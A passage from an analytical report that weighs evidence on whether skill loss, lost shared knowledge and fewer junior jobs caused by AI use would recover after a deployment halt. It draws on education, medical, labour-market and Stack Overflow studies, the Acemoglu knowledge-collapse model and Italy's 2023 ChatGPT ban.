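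Two experiments with fractions also found lower solve rates after AI use, with 0.57 versus 0.74 without it in one and 0.71 versus 0.77 in the other. The larger gap is less reliable because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could pass that check by copying the assistant's answers. In the other experiment, they screened people beforehand with problems that everyone attempted without the assistant.

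Part of the gap comes from giving up. Participants could skip questions without penalty, and in the reading test those who had used AI skipped 8% of them, while the others skipped 1%. Skipping explains about half of the difference if they would have solved every question they skipped. They may have skipped more because they were annoyed at suddenly losing the assistant, and that annoyance might pass within the hour. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, so they do not know whether the effect lasts.

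Using the assistant for hints seems to do little harm. In the better fractions experiment, people who asked it for hints later had a solve rate of 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 of people who never had it. The 61% of assistant users who said they used it mainly to get answers later had a solve rate of 0.65. Participants chose how to use the assistant, but the groups had started with similar scores.

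People given simulated AI help in a logic-puzzle experiment still improved, but by less than people who worked without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults put six objects in order from five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66, and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32.

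A difference as large as the one between the no-help and cheap-help groups would arise by chance almost one time in ten. Final accuracy was also about the same in all three groups. These results are weak evidence that AI slowed learning and no evidence that anyone lost a skill.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a clearer effect among programmers. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant, and they scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards. The gap was widest in debugging, or finding and fixing mistakes in code. Those with the assistant had less practice at this, since the typical participant ran into one error with it and three without it.

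Groups of programmers who left the writing or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, while groups who had it explain code or concepts averaged between 65% and 86%. The groups had only two to seven members each, and again people had chosen their own way of working. The quiz was the only test, and nobody in the experiment could have lost the skill because nobody had it beforehand.

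Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in schools, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the experiment's four 90-minute mathematics sessions, held in autumn 2023 and covering about 15% of the term's material. Some pupils practised with only textbooks and notes, some with a program much like ChatGPT, and some with a version designed as a tutor, which gave hints but not answers. The ChatGPT-like program raised practice scores by 48%, but pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than the textbook group in the exam that followed, which they took without AI.

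Pupils who used the tutor largely avoided this harm and did about as well in the exam as pupils with books. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar result for feedback that helps learners decide when to hand work to an AI system. Their later unaided scores were close to those of people who had never had AI help. Better design could therefore reduce the harm without a halt, though learners did not do clearly better than those without AI in either case.

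Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that the Turkish pupils took the exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice. The 17% therefore measures what they failed to learn that day and doesn't show whether they caught up before the end of term.

At least one large experiment found no harm once people stopped using AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to analyse a business problem and write an email proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the task without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better.

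This result is compatible with the others because the questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, and the assistant may well have told them the cause. Liu's and Bastani's teams set new problems, which is closer to what people would face after a halt. Effort also mattered in Argentina, where heavy users of the assistant did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had worked hard on the task themselves.

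Sometimes people who use AI end up no more or less skilled than they would have been without it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. After a halt, these consultants would lose GPT-4's help, but they would not lack a skill they would otherwise have had.

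### Tests days, weeks or years later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) is one of the few studies that tested the same people twice. Fifty-five computer science students completed three programming tasks using either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it. They scored 41% on recall questions immediately afterwards, against 53% for the web search group, and 39% against 52% two days later.

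The gap did not close, but neither group had much reason to study the material in the meantime, so Bergh and Vassar were measuring forgetting. Both groups forgot about the same small amount. They also cite an earlier study of beginners learning to program in Python, in which AI use had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

A 2025 trial by André Barcaui tested students after a longer gap. In the trial, 120 undergraduates studied a topic with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the other group 68.5%. As in the programming study, the students had no lessons designed to help them catch up, and the ChatGPT group did not catch up on their own within six weeks. This is unsurprising, since they may never have learned the missing material.

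Rani and colleagues followed the same people for four weeks as they used an AI system to check claims. *Verification Learning Theory* reports that the participants' unaided accuracy on new claims fell over that time. This might be a real loss of skill, but there was no comparison group without AI, so boredom could also explain the fall. Trattner adds that the fall appeared in tests taken right after each session with the AI, and that accuracy at the start of sessions did not detectably improve.

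*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to move points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, so a student who would have got 70% right would get about 64%.

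The fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. An unrelated decline in students' mathematics would not explain why the odds on unsupervised tests rose by 85%. Several of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, but a finding that its customers are learning less is unlikely to help the company. The data compare successive groups of students, so the most likely explanation is that later students learned less in the first place.

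Strömberg and colleagues found much larger effects among 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county. They asked pupils when they had started using AI and compared their exam results with those of pupils who had never used it. Within six months of starting, pupils scored 20% lower in monthly closed-book exams than they otherwise would have. The effect on entrance exams took about two years to develop fully, and reached 18% for college and 24% for senior high school.

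Most of the loss was among the four-fifths of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Those who spent as long on it as pupils without AI lost little. These findings assume that, without AI, users' and non-users' results would have changed in the same way. A pupil who is losing interest in school might both take up a chatbot and do worse in exams, and the method can't fully separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of losing interest.

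Neither set of records shows what happens when students stop using AI, because researchers had no group that stopped. The nearest thing to a recovery is that the estimated loss among Chinese pupils after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so the pupils or their teachers may have been adapting.

### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

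The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the decline, they lost a skill they once had. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes between the two periods could also have caused it. The same months included autumn, winter and part of the pandemic.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several weaknesses in the study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and a faster withdrawal could by itself lower detection. It is also unclear whether all the later patients had entered the unassisted group at random. The patients differed too. The later group contained more men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, which would tend to hide a fall in detection. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for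 such differences, the odds of detection were still 31% lower in the later group.

The evidence of a decline in other measures is weaker. The average number of adenomas found per examination dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' view that these results are hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. They fit better with a small loss that mainly affects detection of the least dangerous growths. But even a small loss matters, because a patient can die of a cancer that began as a missed adenoma.

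A longer Japanese study, by contrast, found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so the researchers could compare examinations with and without it over the same period. After matching patients on their characteristics, they analysed 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved over the three years, and the weaker ones did not change.

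*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this reassuring. It also notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team. The study also didn't include doctors who had never used AI, who might have improved faster. Even so, three years of data are much better evidence about lasting decline than three months. A large permanent loss of detection skill among experienced doctors now looks unlikely, but a small or temporary one remains possible.

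Both studies measured unassisted work while AI was still in regular use. A doctor who relies on AI to mark the screen one day may look less carefully the next, when there are no marks. That habit might disappear a few weeks into a halt, or she might need training to break it. Nobody has removed the AI from such centres and then tracked detection month by month.

Evidence from other hospital work is mostly anecdotal. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes specialists who plan radiation treatment with an AI tool. In a workshop, researchers asked a couple of these planners to make a plan from scratch and concluded that the planners had lost some of their sharpness. One planner said that if the tool were unavailable for a week, "the ground will give way". The exercise was informal and didn't measure how much skill the planners had lost or how quickly they could regain it.

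### How fast experts relearn

Older research on skills people stopped using fills some of the gap. In a 1998 meta-analysis that combined results from 53 articles, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones. Working professionals who use AI probably lose less skill than these figures suggest, because they still practise parts of the job every day.

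Airline pilots are a closer comparison because they have worked with automation for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even when they said they rarely practised those skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If AI affects other professions in the same way, surgeons' manual skills would decline less than their judgement about unusual cases.

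Psychologists often measure relearning by savings, the share of the original learning time that someone saves when learning the same thing again. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, using himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to relearn them. In 1962, Edwin Fleishman and James Parker studied a skill more like flying. They trained people over many sessions to keep a moving target centred with aircraft-like controls, and called them back up to two years later.

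| Skill | Time without practice | What relearning took |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of meaningless syllables | One day | About two-thirds of the original time |
| Lists of meaningless syllables | 31 days | About four-fifths of the original time |
| Tracking a target with aircraft-like controls | Up to two years | A few minutes |
| Taking off and landing an airliner | More than 90 days | Three supervised take-offs and landings, under U.S. rules |

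The last row is a regulator's judgement about what is safe, not a measured relearning time. The big difference between syllables and tracking comes partly from the type of skill and partly from how thoroughly people had learned it. Ebbinghaus stopped practising soon after he could recite a list without a mistake, whereas the trackers kept practising for weeks.

Thorough learning protects mental skills too. In 1991 Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall tested adults on the algebra they had learned at school up to fifty years earlier. Those who had taken college mathematics at the level of calculus or above had forgotten very little, even if they hadn't used algebra since. Among those who had done equally well at school but taken no college mathematics, scores fell almost to the level of guessing over the same period.

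Like the people who went on to calculus, most experienced professionals have used their basic skills for years, so they would probably regain most of their former ability within days or weeks of working without AI. In a 2013 colonoscopy trial by Susan Coe and colleagues, doctors who attended short training sessions on finding adenomas raised their detection rate from 36% to 47%, while untrained colleagues stayed at about 35%. The improvement was almost twice as large as the Polish fall. The doctors had not been using AI, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that doctors would not need years to regain their detection skills.

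*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, also describes the loss of a skill as the easiest of these problems to fix in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. A deployment halt would automatically bring back that practice for everyday tasks, but not for emergencies too rare to come up in an ordinary working week. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators for that reason, and a hospital whose doctors had come to rely on AI for unusual cases would have to organise similar drills.

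*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is more pessimistic and uses a mathematical model to argue that dependence on AI can become irreversible. To support the model, it fits a forgetting rate to each of four cases, including the Turkish pupils, the Polish doctors and airline pilots. Each rate is chosen to match a single observed decline, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. Nobody measured what happened to those pupils, doctors or pilots once they resumed practice. A threshold like the one in Battu's model is more plausible for a profession that has lost its teachers than for one doctor whose colleagues can still help her.

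### People who never learned

A beginner who relied on AI has little to relearn, because they never fully learned the skill. Some doctors call this never-skilling, to distinguish it from deskilling. It is harder to notice than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* points out that deskilling shows up when someone does worse on a test they used to pass. A student who has never done the work alone has no earlier score to compare with, and may believe that good marks on homework done with AI reflect real ability.

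The school closures of the COVID-19 pandemic are the best evidence of what happens when something disrupts learning and then stops. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies from 15 countries, Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues found that pupils had lost about 35% of a school year's learning. The deficit appeared early in the pandemic. Ordinary lessons kept it from growing but had not closed it by the time of the latest studies in 2022, although most schools had reopened long before.

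Schools can't easily close such gaps with ordinary lessons because these build on earlier material. A pupil who never mastered fractions struggles with algebra even if the teaching is good. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that losses in the Chinese exams built up over two years for the same reason.

Intensive teaching can repair much of the damage. *Not Too Late* (2023), by Jonathan Guryan and colleagues, reports two randomised trials in Chicago that gave each pair of secondary pupils a tutor for one lesson every school day. A year of this raised mathematics scores by between 0.18 and 0.40 standard deviations, and the gains lasted into later years. A gain of one standard deviation would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the top sixth.

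Strömberg and colleagues' estimates imply a loss of very roughly 0.7 standard deviations in a single subject. If the gains from tutoring added up, closing that gap would take two to four years of daily lessons. Most students have probably lost far less than the heaviest AI users in that county, so a year might be enough for many of them. But those lessons would repair only one subject, and the Chinese pupils fell behind in all of them.

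After a deployment halt, the gap would disappear from secondary schools within about six years, as pupils who had done their own homework replaced those affected. It would remain in the workforce, where the affected pupils might spend forty years, though some would learn what they needed on the job. The gap might also fade in subjects that people never use again, because everyone forgets them, as Bahrick and Hall's non-mathematicians did. It would last longest among people whose later learning depended on what they had missed, such as engineering students with weak algebra.

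A pause in training new AI models would hardly help, since students would keep using existing ones. A six-month deployment halt might be long enough for most experts to recover their everyday skills. Students would mainly avoid new gaps during those months, unless schools used the time for extra teaching.

| Harm, after a deployment halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up sooner after losing an assistant | Fades without help, probably within days | Weak, because researchers tested people only once |
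| Experts' everyday skills that have declined | Fades without help, as normal work restores practice | Moderate from older research; weak for AI users |
| Experts' skills for rare events | Lasts until repaired, by drills or refresher courses | Moderate, mainly from aviation |
| Skills that students never learned | Lasts until repaired, by extra teaching | Moderate, from exam records and pandemic school closures |
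| Deaths caused by people out of practice | Cannot be repaired | Weak on whether AI has caused any |

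## Shared knowledge and the training of newcomers

People who learn less have less to teach others. A programmer who solves a hard problem may post the solution online, and a senior lawyer teaches a junior one by correcting her drafts. When AI does this work, the solution stays in a private chat and the junior lawyer may never be hired. A halt would return the work to people, but shared knowledge and training would recover only if enough people still knew the subject.

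### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how a society could lose its shared knowledge this way. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor works through a difficult case to learn about her patient, but she also learns a little about the disease, which eventually benefits other doctors. Her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to matter to her, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

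Agentic AI, here meaning systems that advise people on their particular case, gives a doctor less reason to study the case herself. As she and her colleagues study less, their shared knowledge shrinks. Facts about a case are useless to a doctor who can't interpret them, so with less shared knowledge, the next cohort gains less from studying and studies even less.

The law of motion for the stock is

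X₍t+1₎ = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X₍t₎ + λIe₍t₎))

X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the facts. Each person's effort is e, the number of people who pool what they learn is I, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock. Σ² is how much the world changes each period, which makes old knowledge out of date. If nobody learns anything, 1/X rises by Σ² every period and X falls towards zero.

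Whether knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. At an ε of 4, a 10% cut in the reward lowers effort by about a third. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, the reward for learning is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). Keeping the stock constant takes effort proportional to X². If ε is below 4, people make more effort than this when the stock is small, so it grows back from any level above zero. If ε is above 4, they make too little effort, and a small stock shrinks to zero.

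When ε is below 4, the stock therefore settles at a single positive level, which is lower the more accurate AI is. When ε is above 4, the stock settles at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point. At a critical accuracy the high level and the tipping point meet, and above that accuracy the stock falls to zero from any starting point.

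### How long a halt would have to last

A halt to the use of agentic AI restores the reward for learning, which is enough for a full recovery if ε is below 4. If ε is above 4, the outcome depends on how far the stock of shared knowledge has fallen and on whether AI will return.

Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to show how the timing works. If ε is 10, Σ² is 0.1, and the other constants are set so that the stock settles at 5 without AI, then the tipping point without AI is 0.85. If AI becomes so accurate that people stop learning altogether, the stock falls to 0.91 after nine periods and to 0.83 after ten. A permanent halt after nine periods would bring the stock back to nine-tenths of its old level, but only after another 22 periods. A halt after ten periods would be too late for the stock to recover, because it would already be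 below the tipping point.

A temporary halt has to rebuild more knowledge than a permanent one. Suppose a weaker AI returns afterwards and lowers effort by about two-fifths at any given level of knowledge. That raises the tipping point to 1.21, and a stock of 0.91 would need twelve periods without AI to climb past it. If the halt ended after eleven, the stock would be at 1.16 and would fall to zero once AI returned.

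For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-phase policy. A moratorium first blocks agentic AI completely until the stock of shared knowledge has recovered far enough. The government then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best for people in the long run. The proof assumes that the stock starts above the tipping point that exists without AI, because below that point even a permanent moratorium would fail. If the stock is still high, the cap alone is enough. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, leaves this exception out of its summary and says that "a two-phase policy is necessary".

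A training pause would work a little like the cap, since it would stop developers from training more accurate AI systems. But they could still make existing systems more useful by connecting them to people's files and records, which would let the systems give the kind of personal advice that poses a risk in the model.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, note that an explicit cap on AI accuracy would be hard to enforce because no company wants to make its product worse and regulators would struggle to define accuracy, let alone check it in other countries. They prefer to improve how people pool what they learn, for example through better public archives. In the model, better pooling raises the high level of knowledge and lowers the tipping point, and it doesn't require a halt.

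### How plausible a collapse is

Nobody has measured ε for learning. Kallel and El Louadi call it the "pivotal unknown" and expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1, well below the 4 that a collapse requires. Learning may respond more strongly than hours do, but it would have to respond much more strongly to cause a collapse.

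The threshold of 4 could be too high. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider the case where contributions to common knowledge fall faster than effort. If they fall with the square of effort, collapse becomes possible at an ε of 2. This case might describe programmers who still learn but no longer write up their solutions for strangers.

Even when ε is above the threshold, the stock may take a very long time to fall to the tipping point. If ε is 5 instead of 10 in the example above, and the stock without AI is still 5, the tipping point drops from 0.85 to 0.003. People would then have to stop learning for more than 3,000 periods before a halt came too late.

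Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the model's assumption that everyone learns for private gain. Many older experts teach because they care about their pupils or their field, and AI advice does not remove that motive. Their teaching would add some knowledge to the common stock even if beginners made no effort, so the stock would never reach zero.

The objection is strong. In the example with an ε of 10, teachers who kept up just 0.4% of the original flow would remove the tipping point once AI had stopped, although recovery would be very slow. But this only works while there are experts to do the teaching, and a profession that stops training beginners runs out of experts within a working lifetime.

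Acemoglu and colleagues obtain a similar result for synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves. In games and formal mathematics, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so AI can add real knowledge without human effort. The common stock of knowledge can then settle only at a level above zero. Kallel and El Louadi go further and argue that AI already adds to general knowledge in science, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins. If AI adds enough, the common stock could grow even while people learn less.

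A deployment halt that covered scientific AI systems would immediately restore people's reasons to learn but also end those systems' contribution to shared knowledge, although their published discoveries would remain. A halt limited to personal advice would therefore do more for shared knowledge than one covering all AI.

### Public questions and answers

Programmers have largely stopped asking one another questions in public. Stack Overflow received 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Some of the decline came before ChatGPT. Yearly questions fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderators. At that rate of decline, the site would have received about 820,000 questions in 2025, but it received 109,000.

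Comparison with similar sites also suggests that AI reduced activity on Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

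Easy questions disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while complex knowledge persists.

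But these are shares of a total that has almost vanished. If the shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. This is probably a more serious loss than the drop in basic questions, because most basic questions are already answered in the site's archive of 24 million questions, while an advanced question about a new tool may have no public answer anywhere.

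Some of the discussion may have moved instead of ending. Kallel and El Louadi note that figures for one site cannot show whether knowledge was lost or moved to private chats and company wikis. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts in Reddit communities where people ask one another for information rose by 5% relative to other communities. The true change could be zero, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%.

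Wikipedia has also held up much better than Stack Overflow. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions, six of them from countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. According to The Living Library's *The Death of Wikipedia*, page views, visitors, edits and editors did not fall, but growth was weaker where people could use ChatGPT. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing found so far as muted. Acemoglu and colleagues cite one study that found less reading and writing of articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Wikipedia's editors mostly write because they want to, like the teachers Robbins describes, which may be why they have continued.

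Bans on AI-written answers are the closest thing to a test of a halt. Eighteen communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, introduced them within about four months of ChatGPT's release. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) compared these communities with similar ones that had no ban. The bans raised the number of questions by 13%, but the share that received an accepted answer in the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology and mathematics.

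*Unraveling the Impact* found the opposite on Stack Overflow itself, where questions, answers and first-time contributors all declined after a ban. But the ban came within days of ChatGPT's launch, so the launch could explain much of the decline. In both studies, people could still ask ChatGPT their questions. A deployment halt would remove that option and should send many more of them back to public sites.

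After a halt, programmers who went back to Stack Overflow might find few people there to answer. The site's early growth suggests that this would not last long, because it launched publicly in September 2008 and was receiving 44,923 questions a month by January 2010. Programmers who remember how such a site works could probably build another in a year or two. The answers that nobody wrote in the meantime would still be missing, but many would concern software that people had stopped using.

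### Fewer first jobs

Public sites can recover quickly only if there are experts to answer questions, and most experts learned their trade in a junior job. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, who used American CVs and job advertisements, found a similar decline in junior employment at firms that adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer juniors, not because they dismissed more.

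Other economists doubt that AI is the cause of the decline. Technology companies hired too many people in 2021, and American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson's team still found the decline when they allowed for changes that affected whole firms and when they left out technology companies, which answers part of this objection. But firms may cut junior posts first in any downturn, and a shortage of money could hit the exposed occupations hardest for reasons unrelated to AI.

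Danish records show much less change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official data on their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbot use on pay and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than about 2%. An average across all workers can hide a fall among beginners, so the Danish and American findings could both be right. All these data end by 2025, and AI systems have since become able to complete much longer tasks.

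If AI caused the loss of junior jobs, a long deployment halt would bring many of them back, because someone would have to do the work. A short halt might not, because a beginner often costs an employer more than she produces in her first months, and training her pays off over years. An employer who expected AI back in six months would be more likely to pay existing staff for overtime than to hire a beginner.

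### The missing cohort

A halt would mainly help people who had not yet started looking for work. Suppose a profession with forty-year careers normally hires 1,000 beginners a year, and AI reduces this to 800 for five years before a halt restores the old number. The profession is then short of 1,000 people, only 2.5% of its normal workforce of 40,000. But ten years later it will have a fifth fewer people than normal with ten to fifteen years' experience, the group from which it normally chooses its team leaders and teachers. The shortage moves to more senior levels as the cohort ages and ends only when it retires, unless employers hire older beginners.

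Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how such gaps affect an economy. In the model, beginners pick up unwritten know-how by working beside experts on simple tasks. A firm that automates those tasks saves on wages immediately, but later employers and later generations bear most of the loss. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than is good for society. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points.

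Over thirty years, that would leave output between 1.5% and 10% lower than it would otherwise be. A halt could restore the old growth rate, but the economy would probably not close the gap in output by itself, because each generation learns from the one before. These figures depend on how much entry-level work AI takes over and how much people learn from that work, and both are uncertain.

Apprenticeship can decline without AI too. In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer suggests that British skilled trades have already lost knowledge because employers had less reason to train workers who could easily take their skills elsewhere. Fetzer offers no data for this conjecture, but if it is right, ending the use of AI would not by itself revive training in those trades.

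In a 2012 study, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian men who had graduated from college in good and bad economic years. Graduating in a typical recession lowered earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, mostly because graduates moved to better employers. Those with the weakest prospects, judging by their college and subject, could suffer permanent losses.

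Lisa Kahn found a slower recovery in her 2010 study of white American men who left college between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the year they graduated lowered their starting wages by 6% to 7%, and the loss was still 2.5% fifteen years later. The loss had a half-life of about eleven years, which is too long to count as fading without help. Hannes Schwandt and von Wachter later found that Americans who entered the job market in the recession of the early 1980s were also more likely to die in middle age.

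Someone who failed to find a junior programming job in 2025 may do better or worse than these graduates. After a recession, employers reopen the same kinds of jobs, and they might do the same after a deployment halt. Without a halt, or with only a training pause, the jobs may never return. Even after a halt, they would have to compete with new graduates with fresher knowledge. Subsidised apprenticeships open to people several years out of college would address that, and governments could start them without waiting for a halt.

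| Harm, after a deployment halt | Class | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of general knowledge above the tipping point | Fades without help | Weak, from theory alone |
| Loss of general knowledge below the tipping point | Lasts until repaired, by paying people to teach and learn | Weak, since nobody has observed such a collapse |
| Fewer public questions and answers | Fades without help | Strong that AI caused much of the fall on Stack Overflow; weak on recovery |
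| Fewer junior jobs | Fades without help if employers expect the halt to last | Moderate that jobs have declined; disputed how far AI is the cause |
| Lower earnings after a bad start | Fades without help for many; lasts until repaired for others | Moderate, from studies of recessions |
| Shortage of experienced staff in later decades | Lasts until repaired, by training older beginners | Weak, from a model and simple arithmetic |

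## Organisations that depend on AI

An organisation can lose its skills much faster than a whole profession can. If it hands its work to AI and dismisses the staff who did it, within months it may be unable to do that work itself. Managers may not notice the loss while the AI is running. A deployment halt would expose it on the first day, because too few people would know how to deal with incoming claims, calls or test results.

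The relevant measure is the share of its normal work that an organisation could still do without AI. Governments have cut large numbers of users off from AI tools at least three times, once in Italy in 2023 and twice in the United States in 2026. These cases give some idea of how people cope with losing AI tools, although each time most users could switch to another AI system.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

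On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. Programmers across Europe store and share code on GitHub, which publicly records what they do there and when, so economists could compare the activity of Italian programmers with that of programmers in nearby countries.

The earliest study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, and the economists thought output had probably fallen because programmers spent time looking for a way round the ban.

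The 50% fall was in the chance that a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day. It occurred only among users who named an employer or other organisation in their profile. About 4,600 people in the three countries named one, and on an average day only about 110 of them published a release. Their total activity on the site did not fall.

A year later, the same two economists replaced this study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared the output of 36,000 users in the four working days before the ban and the four after it, and found no overall change. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems, though the evidence for this is weak. Less experienced programmers became about 8% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their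 changes. ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners may have wasted time on answers they couldn't judge. It may also have distracted them.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They measured output by counting new projects and changes to code. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

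Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures suggest that programmers adapted while ChatGPT was still unavailable. Output was 7.9% below normal in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Only the first fall is clearly too large to be chance. The fourth may be partly due to a public holiday in Italy on 25 April, which fell on a Tuesday that year. The researchers adjusted for official holidays, but many Italians take the Monday off as well.

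The studies' findings on beginners conflict. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. They write that these novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, but they also report that output by then was not significantly different from its earlier level, so a lasting effect is unproven.

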